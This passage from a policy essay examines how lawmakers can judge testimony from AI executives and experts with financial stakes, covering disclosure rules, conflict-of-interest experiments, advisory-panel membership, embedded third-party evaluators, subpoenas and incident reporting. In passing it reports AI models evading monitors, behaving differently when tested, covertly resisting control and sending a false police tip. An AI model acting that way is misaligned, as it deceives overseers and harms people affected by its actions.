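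Developers reply that others would build the technology anyway. Suppose an executive puts the chance of extinction at 25% if her company stays in the race and 26% if a less careful rival replaces it. By her own estimate, staying saves 80 million lives on average, so she could sincerely believe in the danger and keep building. An executive who believed in the danger but cared only about money would also stay, since leaving would cost her a fortune and barely change her own chance of dying. An executive who did not believe in the danger would stay too. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence about what any of them believes.

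Amodei's history is better evidence. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he took part in a long recorded debate about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories and later recalled that Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise money and win. Amodei had no company of his own to protect then, and cooperation might have made his employer lose its lead. His current request for coordination can't have begun as a strategy for Anthropic, even if it now suits the company.

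The reply that others would build AI anyway is weaker on the difference between a 25% and a 26% risk, which nobody can observe. If the executive's company makes rivals hurry, her presence might raise the risk instead of lowering it, and she should leave. Her salary, shares and reputation all give her reasons to conclude that she should stay. Amodei's own account of the race supports both sides. If developers are only a few months apart, one company's departure would give the world little extra time, but a careful company also has only a few months to work on safety before a rival overtakes it.

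The reply that others will continue anyway can also make itself true. If every developer continues because it expects the others to, each is right about the others and none stops. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticised Amodei for saying that others would go ahead regardless and so ruling out most attempts to prevent that. The AI safety commentator Rob Miles, debating Shapira, thought that Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

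A developer that refuses to quit alone can argue that its rivals would carry on. A binding rule covering all of them would remove that excuse, so the developer's response to such a rule reveals more than its refusal to quit. Amodei's November proposals would bind Anthropic too, although they fall well short of a ban. A committee could also ask him to name in advance the evidence that would make Anthropic stop. He has promised to stop if safe development proved impossible, but he gives up nothing by promising this without saying what evidence would count.

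## Disclosure, exclusion and independent checking

Lawmakers can seldom tell how much a witness gave up by making a statement, so they also need safeguards that don't depend on judging motives. The least restrictive is to require witnesses to disclose their interests. Advisory bodies often go further and exclude people with certain interests. Independent testers and investigators can gather their own evidence, so that lawmakers don't have to rely on a witness's word.

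### What witnesses have to disclose

The US House of Representatives has a disclosure rule known as Truth in Testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a witness who does not appear for a government must submit a CV and disclose:

- federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing, with their amounts and sources
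- related payments, grants and contracts from foreign governments in the same period, with their amounts and countries of origin
- any post as a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject

The grants and payments include those to any organisation the witness represents.

The rule omits most of the financial interests that matter for AI, including salaries, shares, stock options, holdings in investment funds and private donations. A professor would have to report a $50,000 federal grant for AI research, but not $5 million in a developer's shares. The head of a campaign group would have to list her post, but not the donors who fund it.

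Each committee enforces the rule on its own witnesses. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviewed forms that witnesses had filed with three House committees. It concluded from how think tanks filled them in that the rule missed some potential foreign conflicts. A breach has few consequences for a bill, because only a member of the committee that held the hearing can raise it on the House floor, and only after objecting in time during the committee's proceedings.

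House committees can adopt stricter disclosure rules of their own. The Natural Resources Committee asks witnesses about lawsuits that involve the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign contracts still under negotiation. A committee that hears AI executives could therefore add a question about shares without waiting for the whole House to act.

The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees. It generally expects witnesses to file a written statement before a hearing, but leaves questions about their interests to each committee. Altman testified before Senate committees in 2023 and 2025, so the House rule did not apply.

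Even the House form would not have revealed Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI. It asks about government payments and fiduciary posts, so he would have listed his post at the company, which every senator knew about, but not his passive interest in a Y Combinator fund. A question about shares might also have missed the stake, because the fund owned the shares. A better question, to which Altman would have had to answer yes, is whether the witness, a member of her household, or any fund or trust in which she has an interest would gain or lose money if the value of an affected company changed.

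### Penalties for false answers

A required form can also make it a crime for a witness to conceal a stake. Without one, an expert who doesn't mention a stake usually commits no crime. But section 1001 of Title 18, which covers false statements even when they are not made under oath, applies to documents that a law or rule requires people to submit to Congress. The House's standard form includes a warning that knowingly concealing material information from the committee is a crime. If a committee asked about shares on such a form, a witness who knowingly left them out would risk prosecution.

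Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, which can include hiding documents. California's SB 53 forbids the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, even when they are not under oath. It could therefore apply to an essay or open letter that the federal statutes would not cover. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably include a sincere but biased forecast.

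Select committees in the UK Parliament have no counterpart to the US House form for outside witnesses, and rely more on questioning and reputation. They can put a witness on oath, which makes a lie perjury, but they usually do not. Misleading a committee without an oath is a contempt of Parliament, which the House of Commons has little practical power to punish. In 2016 it formally admonished Colin Myler, a former editor of the News of the World, and Tom Crone, the newspaper's former legal manager, for misleading a committee about phone hacking. An admonishment may be embarrassing, but it would do little to deter a witness with a billion dollars at stake.

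### The coin-jar experiment

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure. They argued against relying on it, drawing on an earlier experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which found that disclosure can make advice worse.

Participants acting as estimators guessed how much money was in several jars of coins. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more the closer their guesses were. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was and paid the others more the higher the guess, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. Only some estimators learned how their adviser was paid.

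| Average, in dollars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Difference | 2.27 | 3.35 | 6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3.35 below it otherwise. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when they knew that the estimator would learn how they were paid. Estimators discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Advisers earned more after disclosure, and estimators earned less.

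Estimators discounted the advice too little, even though they knew which way the advisers were biased. Advisers with a disclosed conflict gave suggestions $7.68 higher than advisers paid for accuracy, but estimators increased their discount by only $3.75, about half as much.

Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice, and exaggerated to compensate. They may also have felt that disclosing was honest and entitled them to push harder. Either could happen at a hearing. An executive who discloses that he owns shares in his company may feel freer to exaggerate afterwards, and a senator who has heard the disclosure may wrongly assume that she has corrected for it.

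### When disclosure works

Later experiments have produced different results on how harmful disclosure is. In 2009 Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure helped when people who received biased advice could punish the adviser. In 2013 Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that it made little difference. Sunita Sah and her co-authors also found that people who trusted an adviser less after disclosure sometimes felt more pressure to comply, since refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty. A junior aide in a private briefing might feel this pressure, but a senator who wants to embarrass an executive on television is unlikely to.

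*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported follow-up studies that also tested why disclosure backfires, and found evidence for both strategic exaggeration and moral licence. Recipients discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. A committee could act on this by seating a company's safety director beside an independent tester who has examined the same model, and asking both the same question.

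Reputation can also help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2020), Deck and Tracy again used jars of coins, but the advisers had reputations to protect. The paper concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition only works if clients eventually find out who misled them, which is much more likely for claims about a model's hacking skills than for forecasts of extinction.

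Experiments may overstate how well disclosure works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in laboratory settings that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. An AI executive who sincerely believes his optimistic forecast does not look like a liar, so listeners may not discount the forecast. The article is about medicine, but its reasoning applies at least as well to frontier AI, where the evidence is more ambiguous.

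Disclosure can also lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it when they could. Public pressure on Dan Hendrycks to explain his stake in Gray Swan similarly led him to give it up. This may be the most useful effect for legislatures, because a senator would struggle to correct for a conflict that a witness can remove by selling her shares before the hearing.

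Disclosure works best when listeners know how to use it. A senator can learn little from a form listing forty shareholdings unless someone explains which answer would raise the shares' value. She also needs to know how the witness's answers compare with those of someone with nothing to gain.

### Keeping people with a stake off advisory bodies

A legislature can ask a standing body to assess the risk instead of judging each witness itself. Such bodies usually have rules on who may serve, some much stricter than others.

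| Body | Rule on members' interests | How people with inside knowledge can take part |
|---|---|---|
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) | People with a significant conflict cannot help decide how strongly the evidence links a substance to cancer | As "invited specialists", who share expertise but do not write the interpretation of cancer data or join the evaluation |
| US National Academies | A person with a relevant conflict cannot serve unless the institution publicly explains why the conflict is unavoidable | As members under that exception, or as speakers and reviewers |
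| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | Members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests | Outside the panel, by supplying information to officials |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members serve personally and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests; no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation | As members, since disclosure rather than exclusion is the general rule |
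| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers control the text, while governments nominate an advisory panel | By commenting on drafts |

IARC's approach would suit many AI questions. Suppose a panel wanted to know why OpenAI's monitors failed to stop the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI engineer could explain the monitors, answer questions and correct technical mistakes, then leave before the panel rated the danger. Her account could still mislead the members if nobody else there knew the system, so they would also need access to the system's records.

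The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from bias. They try to balance strong opinions on a committee, but treat a relevant financial interest as a reason to keep someone off it. They also announce proposed members and invite comments, so outsiders can point out interests the Academies missed. They allow exceptions for unavoidable conflicts. These exceptions would probably matter more for AI than for most subjects, since few people without ties to developers have worked on unreleased models, but the Academies would at least have to defend each one in public.

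The EU's criterion is stricter in one respect, because the AI Act's definition of a provider covers small companies as well as large ones. A professor who founded a firm selling software that reads X-rays might therefore fail the independence test, even though the firm has nothing to do with extinction risk. The criterion is looser in another, because the director of a group that campaigns to halt AI development would pass, since a campaign group is not an AI provider. The published declaration should reveal her position, but the rule would do nothing to balance it. A fairer rule would treat a salary from either organisation as a financial interest and require an assessment of how closely it relates to the panel's work.

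The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on the judgement of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers. This protects the text from governments and companies that want to soften it, but it is also a weaker check on Bengio's own stake, through his non-profit LawZero, than a voting committee would be. Reviewers who doubt catastrophic risk are therefore as important to the report as reviewers from companies.

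Recusal, in which a member steps aside from particular decisions, is a compromise between disclosure and exclusion. Suppose Geoffrey Hinton sat on a panel and still had a stake in the AI developer Cohere. He could discuss biological weapons but leave when the panel chose the compute threshold that would decide whether Cohere had to follow the law. Recusal works well for a narrow interest like this, but badly for an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, because almost every recommendation about frontier AI would affect her employer.

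A panel that excluded company employees would still have enough candidates, but it would lose inside knowledge. Its members might produce an excellent review of published research and not know that a model in training had started to evade its monitors. Wei and colleagues recommended building up technical expertise in government and funding AI research independently of industry. Both would reduce what a panel loses by excluding employees, although experts take years to train and developers can hire them away.

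### Who pays, chooses and publishes

Independent testing can make inside knowledge available without letting insiders control the conclusions. Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models and companies' safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do similar work for governments.

Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage cannot catch failures that arise earlier, as the Hugging Face attack did. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work and influence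 from this, but the attack is strong evidence for its argument.

Developers can influence evaluators without paying them. METR relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. OpenAI may have changed nothing, but readers could not compare the post with an earlier draft. A paid evaluator that could publish without OpenAI's approval might have given the public better evidence.

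In September 2026 Conrad Stosz, the former head of CAISI, objected that developers were choosing their own graders. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK institute, told the Associated Press that there were no universal standards for testing AI, unlike in aviation or finance. Developers have tried to fill that gap, and in May OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended how evaluators should design their tests. OpenAI knows a lot about what makes a test misleading, but it should not have the final say on the standards outsiders use to judge it.

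Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can approach |
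| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful actions | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

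The agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, Stosz's employer, indicates how much of his objection remains. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant extra access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce keeps editorial control and plans to publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

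The list of refusals may be as useful as the findings. If Transluce asked for records of a particular test and OpenAI declined without a convincing reason, a senator would know which records to ask for next. The ban on publishing about internal models is a more serious restriction, because lawmakers know least about the models that developers have not released.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits what OpenAI can suppress. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain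 such limits an essential part of the agreement.

These terms fall short of employee-like access, as Transluce acknowledges. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who wanted to report a hidden problem would have good reason to keep quiet.

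OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It had earlier dismissed three safety researchers, who said afterwards that they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information with outside safety collaborators. The researchers have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had a valid case, but the dismissals could still make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators.

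More access would not solve everything. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack in the summer. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the investigators described these limits themselves.

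Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. They want developers to invite them back, which may discourage harsh reports, and they gain donors and customers when people worry about AI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before and offers a monitoring product. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These should help if OpenAI applies them to its relationships with evaluators as well as to individual staff.

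Government institutes avoid some of these problems because taxpayers fund them and they choose their own staff, but they still depend on developers for access. CAISI began in 2023 as a place where companies could submit models voluntarily, and the UK institute also works by agreement with developers. Ministers who want AI to drive economic growth may prefer reassuring results, and officials may withhold findings on security grounds. A committee should therefore ask government testers the same questions about funding, access and publication that it asks private ones.

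Accounting is a partial model. After the scandals of the early 2000s, US law stopped accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies whose books they audited, and required a company's independent directors, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. For AI, a regulator could go further by assigning evaluators, paying them from a fee on all developers, and letting a company request redactions only for security or genuine trade secrets. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but they could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

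### Subpoenas and incident reports

Evaluators can examine how a model behaves, but they may not learn what executives knew or when. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, can uncover those facts. An email written on the day of an event is harder to reinterpret than the account of a witness, who can forget the date or describe the event charitably. For example, Jensen Huang told senators he could not recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Internal messages might show the date.

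Individual members of Congress often begin an inquiry with a letter. Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman to ask about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and its handling of conflicts of interest. A company can ignore such a letter or answer it selectively. Committees can issue subpoenas and often let their chairs do so, which usually leaves the decision to the majority party. The current House rules continue the Judiciary Committee chair's subpoena and litigation powers (Hudiburg, 2025, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*).

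A witness can still refuse to comply with a subpoena. Congress can then refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department may decline to bring charges. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can last beyond the session in which Congress needs the documents. In New York City, the threat of subpoenas apparently brought three developers to a hearing, but SpaceX defied a subpoena that the city issued.

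Broad requests also make it easier for companies to hide information. If a committee demanded every document about safety, a developer could deliver millions of pages and leave the staff to search them. A request for the date, design and result of every biological-risk test on one model since January, including tests the company abandoned, would make hiding evidence much harder and expose selective reporting. Companies will object that such documents are sensitive, but House committees can take evidence in closed session and cannot release it without a vote at a meeting with a majority of members present.

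Incident-reporting laws make companies write down what happened before a committee knows to ask. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that it probably would not have covered the false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police, even though the police would have wanted a report.

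The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of danger, because a company with good monitoring will find more incidents than one that never looks. A committee that punished whoever reported most would encourage companies to look less. Companies may also define incidents differently. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleged in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at the company. OpenAI disputes the suit. Anyone comparing that figure with another developer's would first have to check that both had counted the same kinds of event.

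Committee staff can also compare testimony with published safety plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company uses it to meet requirements in California and the EU. If an executive told a committee that OpenAI would stop training after a certain test result, staff could check whether the framework commits the company to do so.

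### A procedure for one witness

Suppose a House committee has invited a developer's safety director to testify about a new model. The staff could prepare in about three weeks:

1. Send her a form that goes beyond Truth in Testimony. It should ask about pay, shares, options, holdings through funds or family members, outside posts, job offers and any contract that restricts what she can say. A committee can make the form a condition of appearing.
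2. Identify which answers would benefit her. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) already promise members a memo on each witness's background and reasons for appearing, at least three days ahead. The staff could add a line on her stake in each topic. Before reading her statement, members should write down how likely she would be to say the same thing if it were false.
3. Divide her written statement into facts, forecasts and requests. "The model failed to complete our cyberattack test" is a fact that records can confirm. "We will be able to control its successors" is a forecast, and "Congress should override state laws" is a request.
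4. Ask for the records behind the facts, including tests that went badly, incident reports and any unredacted report by an outside evaluator. Hold a closed session for sensitive material, and subpoena what the company refuses to provide.
5. Invite someone with an opposing interest and someone with no evident stake to answer the same questions beside her. A rival's engineer may know which tests she left out. If the majority will not invite them, the minority party can insist on its own witnesses for at least one day of the hearing.
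6. Question her under oath, and for long enough to follow up evasive answers. House rules normally give each member five minutes, but a committee can allow selected members, or its staff, up to an hour. They should ask for the best evidence against her own view, which of two dangers is worse, and what test result would make the company stop.
7. Publish a short note that sorts her claims into those the records confirmed, those they contradicted and those that rest only on her word. Give her a chance to correct factual mistakes before it appears. Members should reserve the discount for her stake for the claims that nobody could check.
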